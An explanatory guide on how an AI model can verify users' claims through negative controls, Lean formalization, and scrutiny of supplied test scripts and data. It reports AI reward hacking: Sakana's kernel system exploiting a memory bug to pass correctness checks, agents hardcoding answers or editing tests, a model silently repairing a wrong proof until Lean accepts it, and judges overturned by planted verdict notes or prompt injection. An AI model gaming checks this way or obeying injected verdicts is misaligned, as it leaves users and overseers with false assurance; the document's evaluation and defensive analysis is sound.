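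Ten million expressions is a small search, since four numbers each raised to one of 60 powers give 13 million. About two of the ten million would match even if none had anything to do with physics. When the assistant recomputes the user's formula and gets 137.036, it confirms the match but learns almost nothing about whether the theory is correct.

The count depends on how complicated a formula the user would have accepted. In the same letters column, the physicist Asher Peres did a similar calculation for formulas of Wyler's type, treating larger exponents as more complicated. By his figures, we would expect about 0.28 chance matches at least as simple as Wyler's. Luck was therefore a good explanation, though not a certain one.

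Amir, Lemeshko and Tokieda (2016), in *Surprises in numerical expressions of physical constants*, used a computer to count how many three-digit and five-digit numbers simple expressions could match. Each expression combined three numbers, chosen from the digits 1 to 9 and five famous constants, with two ordinary operations. These expressions matched about 86% of three-digit numbers but only 1.2% of five-digit ones, so they found it mildly surprising that 6π⁵ agrees with the ratio of the proton's mass to the electron's to five digits. With a longer list of constants, the expressions matched 42% of five-digit numbers.

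An assistant can use the same kind of count as a negative control. It picks meaningless numbers near 137, searches for formulas as complicated as the user's, and counts the matches. If these numbers get about as many matches as 137 does, this shows the user that the original match isn't special. The search should also reflect what the user tried along the way, because weeks of adjusting a formula with a chatbot amount to a search even if nobody wrote a program for it.

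More precise measurements are a harder test, because nobody can fit a formula to digits that aren't known yet. Wyler's formula gives 137.036082, which now misses the measured value by more than 3,500 times the experimental uncertainty. One of Roskies's formulas, which had no theory behind it, gives 137.036007 and is about ten times closer, though still wrong. The proton formula has failed too, since 6π⁵ is 1836.118 and the measured ratio is 1836.153.

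Some matches do follow from a theory. The law for the heat radiated by a black body contains the factor 40.8026…, which equals 2π⁵/15. Amir and colleagues point out that this factor can be derived from Max Planck's theory of radiation without using the measured value. The assistant can ask the user which step of their derivation would have failed if the inverse fine-structure constant had been 138. If the user could have chosen a different exponent to get 138, the derivation did not predict the number.

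Wyler said that his formula came from the symmetries of the equations of electromagnetism, so a count of coincidences could not refute him. The physicist Sean Carroll gave a separate, physical reason for doubt in *Atiyah and the Fine-Structure Constant*, his reply to a derivation of the constant that the mathematician Michael Atiyah announced in 2018. Carroll argued that the constant's value is the messy result of many other quantities. He compared the search for a formula to deriving the average temperature in Los Angeles, but allowed that he might be wrong.

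### Reproduction, replication and interpretation

Suppose a user has three years of data from a sleep tracker and claims that the moon's gravity disturbs the brain, because they sleep 20 minutes less around a full moon. The assistant can recompute the 20 minutes from the file. This is reproduction, which uses the same data. Replication applies similar methods to new data, such as next year's nights. An assistant can't obtain that data from a sandbox, and simulated nights would only repeat the simulation's assumptions. But if the claim is about a program's performance on random inputs, the assistant can replicate the result by generating as many new inputs as it needs.

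Results that can be recomputed from the original data often fail to appear in new data. In *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues (2026) tested 274 published claims on new data, with samples usually large enough to detect the original effect. They found a statistically significant result in the original pattern for 151, or 55.1%. As with choosing a tolerance, the outcome depends on how success is defined, and thirteen ways of judging it gave rates from 28.6% to 74.8%. A user who searched their sleep data for patterns before settling on a link with the moon has even more reason to expect that the link won't appear in a second year of data.

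Even if the 20-minute loss recurred every year, gravity could be the wrong explanation. A full moon is also bright, and light through the curtains would produce the same average. The assistant can help the user look for a case where the two explanations make different predictions. If gravity is responsible, the user should lose just as much sleep under thick cloud or in a windowless room.

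## Writing an argument in a proof assistant

Many claimed proofs contain no figures to recompute, so an AI assistant has to test the reasoning, which it can do by formalizing the argument in a proof assistant. Taylor (2026), in *Lean for the working mathematician*, calls Lean the most popular proof assistant among mathematicians and uses it mainly because its library, Mathlib, holds a large body of checked mathematics to build on.

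Writing an argument in a proof assistant used to take far too much work to do for a stranger's claim. Cook (2026), in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, recalls a rule of thumb that formalizing one page of an undergraduate textbook takes 40 hours. Cook allowed 20 times as much for research and estimated that formalizing OpenAI's 166-page paper on the Navier–Stokes equations would take 132,800 person-hours. OpenAI formalized and checked the proof in 17 hours. Taylor now offers instructions that any mathematician with a subscription to a leading AI model can follow.

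### What the kernel checks

In Lean's logic, every statement is a type and a proof is an object of that type. A small part of Lean, the kernel, checks that the object has that type. ammkrn's *What is the kernel?* describes it as the minimum machinery needed to build expressions in Lean's logic and check them. People and AI models usually don't write these objects by hand but use tactics, which are commands that search for a proof, such as `ring` for algebra and `omega` for whole-number arithmetic. A faulty tactic does little harm because the kernel still has to accept the finished proof.

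The kernel does not check that a definition matches its name. If someone defines `RiemannHypothesis` as 1 + 1 = 2, the kernel will accept a one-line proof of it. It also cannot check whether an assumption is true of the world, or whether the Lean proof follows the user's reasoning.

### From the user's argument to Lean

Suppose a user claims that n³ − n is divisible by 24 for every whole number n. The user argues that n³ − n is the product of three consecutive numbers, n − 1, n and n + 1, and that one of them is a multiple of 3. The user also says that two of them are even and one of those two is a multiple of 4, so the product is a multiple of 8. The user concludes that the product is a multiple of 24, because any multiple of both 3 and 8 is a multiple of 24.

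The assistant first settles the definitions. Mathlib already has whole numbers (`ℤ`) and divisibility (`∣`), so nothing new is needed. Next it states the theorem and writes each of the user's steps as a separate lemma, with the word `sorry` in place of any proof it hasn't found yet:

```
import Mathlib

theorem step1 (n : ℤ) : n^3 - n = (n - 1) * n * (n + 1) := by ring
theorem step2 (n : ℤ) : 3 ∣ (n - 1) * n * (n + 1) := by sorry
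theorem step3 (n : ℤ) : 8 ∣ (n - 1) * n * (n + 1) := by sorry

theorem claim (n : ℤ) : 24 ∣ n^3 - n := by
  rw [step1]
  have h2 := step2 n
  have h3 := step3 n
  omega
```

Lean accepts the last theorem, so the claim follows from the three steps. The assistant then tries to replace each `sorry` with a proof. It proves step 2 by checking the three possible remainders when n is divided by 3. For step 3, it treats odd and even n separately. The odd case works, but for n = 2k the assistant still has to prove that 8 divides (2k − 1) × 2k × (2k + 1), and it has no information about k to use.

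This display lists the known facts above what remains to be proved, and LambdaClass' *The hitchhiker's guide to reading Lean 4 theorems* compares it to a debugger. Here it leads to the user's assumption that two of the three numbers are even, which is true only when n is odd. With n = 2, the product is 1 × 2 × 3 = 6, so the claim is false as stated. If the user adds the word "odd", the whole proof works.

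The counterexample refuted the claim, while the failure of step 3 only showed where to look for one. A step can fail because the model isn't good enough to prove it, because the assistant stated the lemma wrongly, or because Mathlib lacks the necessary theory. If the missing piece is a published theorem, the assistant can add it as an explicit assumption and check the rest. It should then report that it has proved the user's claim assuming that theorem.

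The assistant must also avoid repairing the argument. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra Ultra a wrong proof of a true statement, that p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1. The proof factored p(x) as (x − 1)(x + 1)². The model worked out the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and used them to write a valid Lean proof. A user could easily take that as confirmation of the original proof. If the model had been required to prove the original proof's factorization as a separate lemma, it would have failed, because at x = 0 the polynomial is 1 and the factored version is −1.

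Bastounis and colleagues explain that this is what we should expect if the model's only goal is to get Lean to accept something. The model revises the proof until Lean accepts it, and a repaired or completely different proof counts as success. So the assistant should find out whether the user is asking if the theorem is true, which any valid proof can show, or if their own proof is right, which requires lemmas that match the user's steps.

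### Files that pass without proving much

A file can also pass Lean's checks and prove much less than it seems to. Each row of the table gives a tiny example, and the last column shows whether the command `#print axioms`, which lists everything a theorem takes on trust, would reveal the problem:

| Problem | Tiny example | Revealed by `#print axioms`? |
|---|---|---|
| Unfinished proof | `theorem t : 2 + 2 = 5 := by sorry` | Yes |
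| Added axiom | `axiom a : 2 + 2 = 5`, then `theorem t : 2 + 2 = 5 := a` | Yes |
| Compiled evaluation | A function that returns 0 has a "fast version" that returns 1, and Lean accepts that it returns 1 | Yes |
| Contradictory hypotheses | "If n < 3 and n > 5, then 2 + 2 = 5" | No |
| Definition that carries the conclusion | "Call an even number regular if it is the sum of two primes. Every regular number is the sum of two primes." | No |
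| Subtraction that stops at zero | `(3 : ℕ) - 5 = 0` | No |
| Division by zero | `(1 : ℝ) / 0 = 0` | No |

Lean's warning about `sorry` is easy to miss in a long output. An added axiom may have an impressive name, such as `resonance_principle`, and contain the step that the user needed to prove.

Compiled evaluation speeds up long calculations. Lean's `native_decide` tactic runs a calculation as a compiled program and accepts the answer without having the kernel compute it. Lean also lets an author attach a separate compiled version to a function, and the kernel doesn't check that this version matches the function's original definition.

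Anything follows from a contradiction, so a theorem with contradictory hypotheses is vacuously true. The contradiction in the table is easy to see, but in a real file the hypotheses might be spread over several definitions. The assistant can guard against this by proving in Lean that at least one example meets all the hypotheses.

Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. The definition of "regular" makes this trivially true of regular numbers. A user could name the result `goldbach_for_regular_numbers`, but it proves nothing about the conjecture without a proof that every even number above 2 is regular.

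The last two rows are deliberate conventions that save mathematicians from proving that every subtraction and division makes sense before writing it down, but they cause trouble when the author forgets them. If a user defines profit as revenue minus cost and writes both as natural numbers (the whole numbers from 0 up), Lean will accept a proof that the trading rule never loses money. Similarly, if speed is defined as distance divided by time, an object that jumps 100 kilometres in no time has a speed of 0 and therefore obeys any speed limit.

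Other default values are harder to spot. Bastounis and colleagues give an example that amounts to defining a number as the smallest n that is not the sum of two natural numbers. No such n exists, because n = n + 0. But Lean's function for finding the smallest member of a set returns 0 when the set is empty, so the file compiles even though it contains proofs about a number that does not exist.

### Checking the axioms and the checker

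The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* gives guidelines for anyone who claims a proof. The code should be in a properly formatted project that compiles without errors. The build should include the file with the main theorem, because an error in a file outside the build would go unnoticed. `#print axioms` should list no axioms beyond Lean's three standard ones, `propext`, `Classical.choice` and `Quot.sound`. Finally, the code should prove what its author claims.

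Compiling a proof can be difficult. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, tried to compile Anthropic's 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. In *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on his Xena Project blog, he describes putting the code in a sandbox and running out of memory. He would make no claims about the proof until Anthropic provided access to a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. An assistant whose sandbox is too small should likewise report that it could not compile the file.

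The output of `#print axioms` is good evidence but not a guarantee. Rute (2025) pointed out in a discussion among Lean users that the command is user-interface code, which may have bugs, and argued that a proper checking tool should not rely on it. According to Lean's reference manual, the result is meaningful only if the formal statement matches the intended one and the people who wrote any imported libraries are honest. The manual also warns that merely building a malicious library can compromise the user's system, after which no further check can be trusted.

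The manual recommends `lean4checker`, which runs the finished proofs through the kernel again, to protect against simple attacks. For a file that might be malicious, its "gold standard" is `comparator` together with an external checker. The assistant gives `comparator` a trusted version of the statement, and the tool checks that the submitted proof proves exactly that statement. An external checker such as `nanoda` is a separately written kernel, which is unlikely to have the same bugs as Lean's own.

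Kernel bugs are rare, but they do occur. On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about a simple rule for generating numbers. The proof contained no `sorry` but exploited a kernel bug. Three days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of a contradiction. Lean's developers pushed a fix within an hour of Gopinathan's report, according to their account, which skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*.

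According to the release notes from Lean (2026), the bug could also get past `comparator`. `nanoda` did not have this bug, but Kumar showed that a single file could exploit it and a different bug in `nanoda` at the same time. In September, Lean (2026) reported fixing three more soundness problems found by using AI to attack the kernel.

A file that a user wrote with a chatbot is much more likely to contain a loaded definition than a kernel exploit. Still, a model that is rewarded whenever Lean accepts its proof could find an exploit by accident, so the assistant should use the latest version of Lean and an external checker for any surprising result.

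### Misformalization

None of these tools can check whether the formal statement matches the user's claim. A misformalization is a formal statement that differs in meaning from the informal claim, and it can be hard to spot even in one line. Xena gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem which states that aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3. This version is false because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. It still compiles because, until somebody tries to prove a statement, Lean checks only that it makes sense.

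With this mistake, Lean would accept the three zeros as a counterexample, and the assistant might tell the user that a true theorem is false. Other errors, such as contradictory hypotheses, make a claim too easy to prove and lead to false confirmation. A sudden refutation or a surprisingly short proof is therefore a reason to reread the formal statement.

Checking the formalization is hard because the user often can't read Lean and the assistant, which can, may have misunderstood what the user meant. It is better to ask the user about specific cases in plain words, such as "may a, b or c be zero?" or "what should the speed be if no time passes?" Asking "is this formalization correct?" is unlikely to help, because a user who can't read the code will probably say yes.

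*Asking the Right Question* (2026) argues that the reader doesn't have to follow the proof and needs to understand only the statement, the definitions and the assumptions, which are usually much shorter. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in about 17 million lines of Lean. According to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, the organization that develops Lean ran it through the checker and declared "full confidence" in it a day later. The proof is too long for any human to read, but Mathlib's definition of the Riemann hypothesis takes only a few lines.

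Other statements are far longer. Xena describes a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture that rests on more than 10,000 lines of code, because Mathlib lacks some of the necessary definitions. The classification of finite simple groups, which the company Axiom Math formalized in October, depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, 26 exceptional cases in the classification. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's code proves it, because a wrong definition of one of those groups would probably make the list of groups incomplete and the theorem false. That argument doesn't apply to most users' claims, where a mistake in the statement could just as well make the statement easier to prove.

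For a well-known conjecture, the assistant can use a formal statement that someone else has written and checked. Google DeepMind's Formal Conjectures repository collects such statements for open problems. Rute (2025) described a proposal by Elliot Glazer to give each open problem its own file. If someone claimed a proof, anyone could paste it into the file and show them that it didn't compile, changed the theorem or assumed extra axioms. Rute sympathized but thought the files might be useful only for dealing with cranks. An assistant that receives many such claims would have more use for the files than most mathematicians would.

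#### Testing a statement

For a new claim, the assistant can test the formal statement in several ways.

Back-translation is the most common check. A fresh model, which hasn't seen the user's wording, translates the Lean statement into English, and the user compares the result with what they meant. This catches a missing hypothesis or a "for all" that should be "there exists". It may well miss the error in the Fermat example, though, because "for all natural numbers a, b, c" is a faithful translation, and a user who starts counting at 1 won't notice that Lean's natural numbers include 0. Bastounis and colleagues object that the back-translation may itself be unfaithful, so someone has to check that too. Back-translation therefore doesn't prove that the Lean statement is right, but for a statement of one or two lines the comparison is quick and often worth making.

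Proving known consequences is a stronger check that the formal version matches what the user meant. If a user defines a new kind of number, the assistant should be able to prove in Lean that the user's examples qualify and that obvious non-examples do not. If the user claims a general formula, the assistant should be able to derive the special cases already in textbooks from the formal version. It should also test 0, which would have exposed the faulty version of Fermat's theorem, as well as 1 and the empty set, because these are the cases where Lean's conventions most often differ from ordinary usage.

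Two models can also formalize the claim separately, and the assistant can then try to prove in Lean that the two versions are equivalent. If they aren't, the difference usually shows what needs clarifying. Even if they are equivalent, both models may have misread the user in the same way.

#### How often translations go wrong

Bastounis and colleagues describe a project in which Meta used AI to translate 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean in spring 2026. Meta announced 45,000 verified declarations, and its paper reported that 56% of the target statements in one book had been formalized. Jack McCarthy went through those statements, could not find one without a fatal error, and put the true figure at 0%. In the algebraic geometry book, Brian Nugent found that the results the system had proved, about 60% of the total by Meta's count, were exactly those already in Mathlib.

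These figures each come from one reader's look at one book, so they don't give an error rate for the whole project. Translating a textbook is also harder than translating one claim. But Meta had mostly used other AI models to check that the translations were faithful, and those models missed errors that people found quickly. An assistant should be cautious about relying only on a second model's approval.

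Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can always tell whether a definition like the one above specifies an actual number, even if it could solve the halting problem (deciding whether any given program will ever stop). This rules out a perfect automatic translator, but we can infer little from it about how often a good model will mistranslate the short statements most users bring.

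Even if the main statement is right, the Lean proof can differ from the paper's. OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes paper with a Lean version. One estimate in the paper needs four more derivatives of the input than of the output, but the closest Lean theorem needs five, which makes it weaker. Another bound has a different form and a different argument behind it in Lean. Bastounis and colleagues take no position on whether the paper's proof is correct. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen believes the Lean code solves the problem, and that OpenAI thinks its models may have found two distinct proofs. We can therefore trust the theorem more than the paper's explanation of it.

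An announcement can also go beyond the theorem Lean checked. In October OpenAI announced a proof that pure Yang–Mills theory, a framework that underlies particle physics, exists mathematically, and described this as part of a Millennium Prize problem. *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, a blog post, objects that the official problem description specifically excludes the weak kind of existence that the released Lean code establishes. If the objection holds, Lean correctly checked a theorem that does not settle that part of the prize problem.

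### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. Many of the manuscripts would be hard to judge by reading. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI slop and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them to him, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026).

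By Xena's count, about 45% of the manuscripts came with some Lean code. According to OpenAI's repository, about 42% of the main results have a formal proof. The code may not cover the result in a paper's title. Xena reports that of 290 theorems with Lean code, around 38 (13%) have code that does not even state the paper's main theorem. One manuscript claims to prove Lech's conjecture, a problem in algebra that has been open since 1960, in full generality, but the main theorem in its Lean file is Corollary 5.4 of the paper. OpenAI never claimed that Lean had checked the whole result, but a reader who saw only "comes with Lean code" could easily assume it had.

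OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error. Xena and Zvi (in *New Math from OpenAI*) both report that none of the three had a Lean proof. The formalized papers are probably safer, but the withdrawals are weak evidence for that. One mistake caused all three withdrawals, since two of the papers used a construction from the third. About 55% of the manuscripts had no Lean code, so a single error placed at random would have been in one of those more than half the time.

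The better reason to trust the formalized results is that a proof normally won't compile in Lean if a sign error invalidates a step. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that OpenAI revised 14 other manuscripts, in some cases to correct the statements or clarify the hypotheses. Lean can't catch errors of that kind if the formal version repeats them.

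Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell, thought OpenAI should have announced the Lean-checked manuscripts first. Buzzard looked at 30 of the manuscripts in number theory and found seven relevant, but only one of the seven had a formal proof. In the November post, Buzzard saw no reason to expect the Lean files to fail the tests, but noted that nobody had yet run the tests systematically. Anyone can run them, and an assistant could start with a single paper that a user wants to rely on.

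*How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) supports a large, coordinated effort to formalize mathematics but warns that a hasty one would more likely do lasting damage than good. One wrong definition in a shared library can undermine everything built on it. The same can happen to a user who spends months adding theorems to a file whose first definition was wrong.

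### Scientific arguments with explicit assumptions

Lean can also check reasoning outside mathematics if someone first writes down what the argument assumes. *Self-verifiable LLM-driven science and why it needs human researchers* (Medvedev, Krivoshchapov and Ostarkov, 2026) describes a system that does this. An AI agent proposes a mathematical model and any extra assumptions it needs, then derives an answer in Lean. Once Lean accepts the proof, a person reviews the assumptions and conclusions. If the person rejects any of them, the agent must revise its work.

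The method was tested on four small problems with two agents, one running Claude Sonnet 5.5 and the other GPT-6.1 Sol. The problems were to predict the colour of the next ball drawn from a box, estimate the number of fish in a lake, decide when to add salt to water being heated so that it boils soonest, and predict how long a cup of coffee takes to cool. Both agents reached correct answers with accepted proofs on all four. Reviewers had to read 16 to 97 lines per problem, while the full proofs ran from 115 to 428 lines. Human review took one to six rounds.

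The ball problem shows how those lines affect the answer. Someone has drawn ten black balls from a box of 50. Across similar boxes, the fraction of black balls averages 0.75, with a standard deviation of 0.1. The chance that the next ball is black depends on how we model that variation. With a beta distribution, a common choice for an unknown proportion, the chance is about 82% if the 0.1 describes the actual contents of the boxes, and about 84% if it describes the probability that each ball was black when the box was filled. Lean would accept a correct derivation of either figure, so a person has to choose between them.

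Most scientific arguments also run in the opposite direction from a proof. Scientists start with observations and look for the theory that best explains them, but no amount of data makes the theory follow logically. Medvedev and colleagues acknowledge this and add assumptions, such as a probability model, until the conclusion does follow. This makes the argument easier to inspect, but the conclusion is only as reliable as the assumptions.

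That is a serious limitation when the reviewer is also the person making the claim. The user who thinks the moon's gravity disturbs their sleep might approve the assumption that only gravity could link the two, and would then have a machine-checked proof of their conclusion. Medvedev and colleagues expect future researchers to need a sound understanding of the world and fluency in Lean, and they suggest building databases of assumptions that experts have certified. Until those exist, the assistant can list each assumption in plain English, mark the ones that come from the user's theory, and suggest showing the list to someone who knows the field.

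## Tests, data and scripts supplied by the user

Users often attach a script that tests their claim. Running it and reporting the output is the quickest check, but the script may print "passed" whether or not the claim is true, because whoever wrote it chose the inputs, the pass mark and the comparison code.

The faults in most such scripts are probably honest mistakes. A chatbot may have written the code, as ChatGPT did for Allan Brooks, and the user may never have read it. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark for coding agents, measures how often they pass a test without solving the problem, by writing the expected answers into the program or editing the test. The agents did this much more often on ambiguous problems, some of which were very hard to pass honestly because the expected output was arbitrary. A chatbot asked to demonstrate an impossible result is in a similar position, since only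 a faulty test can pass. The assistant can point to the faulty line and explain what it does without suggesting that the user meant to deceive anyone.

### A script that cannot fail

Suppose a user claims that "prime resonance" breaks RSA keys and attaches this Python script:

```
import math, random

def resonance_factor(n):
    ...   # 200 lines of the user's method

pairs = [(10007, 10009), (100151, 100153), (1000037, 1000039)]
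broken = 0
for p, q in pairs:
    try:
        guess = resonance_factor(p * q)
        assert abs(guess - p) < 0.01 * p
    except Exception:
        pass
    broken += 1
print(f"{broken} of {len(pairs)} keys broken")
```

The script prints "3 of 3 keys broken". As a negative control, the assistant replaces the 200 lines with `return random.randrange(2, n)`, which guesses at random, and the script still prints the same result. A wrong guess raises an error, but the script catches it and adds 1 to `broken` anyway. Someone may have added the `try` only so that one crash wouldn't stop the run.

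Moving `broken += 1` to just after the `assert` fixes this, and the random guesser now scores 0. The `assert` line also accepts any guess within 1% of the factor, but a near miss is useless for breaking a key. The assistant therefore changes the check to require a number between 1 and n that divides n exactly.

A different negative control, `return math.isqrt(n)`, still scores 3 of 3. It returns the square root of n, rounded down. The primes in each pair are only two apart, so the result is the smaller prime. For example, the square root of 10,007 × 10,009 = 100,160,063 rounds down to 10,007. This control fails only when the assistant replaces the pairs with random primes.

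These controls test the harness but not the method. The method's 200 lines might contain a list of the three answers, or they might read `p`, which every function in the script can access. Running the method on new numbers would expose the list. To make sure the method doesn't read `p`, the assistant has to run it in a separate sandbox that receives only `n`.

### A quantum computer replaced by random numbers

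In April 2026, the company Project Eleven (2026) gave Giancarlo Lelli a one-bitcoin prize for breaking a 15-bit elliptic curve key on a public quantum computer. Bitcoin uses 256-bit keys of the same kind. The programmer Yuval Adam then replaced the quantum computer in Lelli's program with a random number generator. According to Protos' *Project Eleven paid a quantum prize for a random number generator*, the program still recovered the key in a comparable number of attempts.

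The quantum computer only proposed candidate keys, and an ordinary program checked them and kept the one that fit. A 15-bit key has at most 32,768 possible values, so 32,768 random guesses have about a 63% chance of including the right one.

Three physics experts had judged the entries. Gidney (2026), a quantum computing researcher, writes in *The predictable failure of the QDay Prize* that he also read the code and thought the quantum circuit looked correct. Careful reading was not enough to find the problem, and the entry may well have been sincere. Gidney had warned the organisers a year earlier. Before that, he had published a joke paper that "factored" every number up to 255 on a quantum computer and worked just as quickly with random numbers. The organisers accepted his criticism two days after announcing the prize.

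### Easy numbers and known answers

In 2024 researchers claimed to have factored a 2,048-bit RSA number on a D-Wave quantum computer. Their paper contained ten such numbers. Gutmann and Neuhaus (2025), in *Replication of Quantum Factorisation Records with an 8-bit Home Computer*, pointed out that the two primes were always 2 or 6 apart, so they can be found from the number's square root. RSA software doesn't generate primes that close together. Gutmann and Neuhaus wrote a program for the VIC-20, a home computer from 1981, and ran it on an emulator. It factored all ten numbers, and each would have taken a real VIC-20 about 16.5 seconds.

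Other records relied on knowing the factors in advance. Demonstrations of Shor's algorithm on 15 and 21 used a "compiled" circuit, which its designers had simplified using the known factors. This cut the number of qubits from 8 and 10, respectively, to 2. In 2013 John Smolin, Graeme Smith and Alex Vargo "factored" a 20,000-digit number with two qubits, which showed how little such a demonstration proves.

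Some numbers that are easy to factor can be recognised in binary. One record from 2019, 1,099,551,473,989, starts with a 1 followed by 14 zeros because both of its factors are just above 2²⁰. The factors are only 12 apart, so Fermat's method finds them on its first try.

Gutmann and Neuhaus propose a fairer test, in which a third party multiplies two random primes of 64 or 128 bits and discards the primes. The experimenters must then factor ten such numbers without first using an ordinary computer to simplify the problem. An assistant can act as the third party in less than a second. If a user's method runs on an ordinary computer, though, passing at these sizes would not show that it threatens RSA.

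### The AI CUDA Engineer

In February 2025 the Tokyo company Sakana AI announced a system that used language models to write faster CUDA kernels, small programs that run on Nvidia's graphics processors. *The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) reported results on KernelBench, a set of 250 tasks that each come with a reference program. The new kernels were reported to be at least as fast as the reference on 186 tasks, with a median speedup of 1.52 times on those tasks, and at least 50 times faster for some operations. The team also released more than 17,000 "verified" kernels. The test harness verified each kernel by comparing its output with the reference program's.

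Outsiders who tried the kernels got different results. TechCrunch's *Sakana walks back claims* (2025) reported that one user measured a threefold slowdown and that Lucas Beyer of OpenAI traced the problem to a subtle bug in the code. In a statement on X, Sakana AI credited readers such as main_horse with testing the kernels and finding that the system was cheating. The system had found "a memory exploit in the evaluation code" that let it avoid the correctness check in a number of cases. The company apologised and strengthened the harness.

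The statement doesn't explain the exploit, but METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had described a similar one six days before Sakana AI's paper. In METR's *Measuring Automated Kernel Engineering* (2025), one result was "way too fast", and the researchers worked out a likely reason. The harness ran the reference program first, and the answer stayed in the processor's memory. The kernel then requested new memory, received the block that still held the answer, and returned it without calculating anything, so its output matched the reference program's.

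Some tasks were also easy to pass without an exploit. KernelBench accepted any output within 0.01 of the correct one, but in some tasks every correct output was smaller than that, so a kernel that always returned 0 would pass. Another task took the average of a softmax, which turns n numbers into n positive numbers that add up to 1, so the answer was always 1/n. METR removed 45 of the 250 tasks for reasons like these. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) describes a kernel that KernelBench graded as correct even though its parallel threads could read results before other threads had finished writing them.

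In *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (2025), Lange, Sun and colleagues at Sakana AI later measured how much difference the loopholes made. They ran a newer version of the system on 200 of the tasks and got an average speedup of 3.13 times, which fell to 1.49 times after they excluded the faulty tasks. That is still a useful gain, so the idea had value even though the first harness failed.

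Calculating the minimum time a task could take on the hardware can catch the most extreme false speed claims. Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* gives the example of multiplying two matrices with 4,096 rows and columns. This takes about 137 billion operations, and an Nvidia H100 processor can do at most about 990 trillion a second, so a kernel that finishes in less than 0.138 milliseconds can't have done the full multiplication.

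### Leaked and invented data

A data file can also reveal the test answers during training. Suppose a user's program diagnoses a disease from blood tests with 99% accuracy. If the same patients appear in the training data and the test data, the program may have memorised their diagnoses. As a negative control, the assistant can shuffle the diagnoses among the patients and rerun the whole script, including the training. The blood tests should no longer predict the diagnoses, so if half the patients have the disease, accuracy should fall to about 50%. If it stays near 99%, the program had access to the test answers during training.

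The data may also be invented. A script written by a chatbot may generate sample data when it can't find the real file, so that the code always runs. The assistant can check for this by removing the data file and running the script again. If the script still produces the claimed result, that result doesn't depend on the user's data. This test won't detect numbers that someone invented before saving the file, so the assistant has to ask how the user collected the data and whether the original records still exist.

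### Output that leaves something out

Even a test written in good faith can mislead an assistant if its output omits something. For example, a script might print "no counterexamples found" but not that it stopped after a minute.

Jeffries (2026), in *Who Verifies the Tools?*, measured the effect of such omissions in an AI research assistant for a historical archive. When the assistant searched for documents from 1920, the search tool reported "Found 20 document(s)". The archive had 4,772 documents from that year, but the tool never returned more than 20.

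Jeffries built 40 cases from four kinds of omission and wrote two versions of the tool's output for each. One left out the important fact and the other stated it. Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro each answered every version five times, which made 1,200 runs. The table gives the share of answers that made an unsupported claim, for the 32 cases that Jeffries had not used to refine the grading:

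| What the output left out | Fact omitted | Fact stated |
|---|---|---|
| How much of the text the tool had searched | 100% | 8% |
| That the list of results was incomplete | 62% | 0% |
| That a page number was an estimate | 100% | 20% |
| Whether a number identified a document or a scan | 100% | 94% |

Asking another model to check the answer didn't solve the problem. For the first three kinds of omission, Jeffries showed verifier models a false answer together with the tool's output. They accepted the answer in all 90 trials where the output omitted the fact and rejected it in all 90 where the output stated it. Jeffries also tested verifiers on 46 false answers that the models had actually given. When asked whether these answers were correct, the verifiers accepted 98% of them, but they accepted none when also given the missing facts.

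These rates don't show how often such omissions occur, because Jeffries chose cases known to cause trouble. The models also couldn't search again, as a working assistant could. The clearer output often included instructions for the model, such as not to say that a word was absent from a document, and these may account for some of the improvement.

An assistant can avoid the first three problems in its own harness by printing the number of cases planned, run, passed, failed and skipped, along with any time limit. It should add the same counts to a user's script before relying on the output. The last row of the table suggests that labels don't prevent every mix-up, so if the training and test files are easy to confuse, the program should stop when it receives the wrong one.

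### Files that tell the assistant what to conclude

The notes that come with a claim may contain a verdict, such as "independently validated by a senior cryptographer". A code comment, or white text on a white page, might also contain an instruction for AI reviewers to report that the proof is correct, which security researchers call prompt injection. The assistant should not follow such instructions, and it should tell the user about them, since the user may have copied the file from somewhere else.

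An assistant that can run tests can still be swayed by a stated verdict. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) asked four AI models to judge whether other AI agents had completed their tasks. The judges could run code, query databases and use other tools to gather evidence. They assessed about 980 pieces of work from five datasets, three times each, and the researchers took the majority verdict. The researchers then repeated the process with a note saying that a domain expert had already reviewed the work and reached the opposite conclusion.

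The note overturned 38% of Claude Opus 4.7's correct verdicts, 28% of GPT-OSS-120B's, 24% of Qwen3-235B's and 11% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's. Even a note whose writer admitted they had "only skimmed" the work overturned about 8% of correct verdicts across the four models.

Often the judge had found the right evidence. In one case it confirmed that an agent had copied all 200 customer records correctly, but then deferred to the expert and marked the work as failed. Brown and colleagues put 75% of Opus's harmful changes and 67% of Sonnet's in this category.

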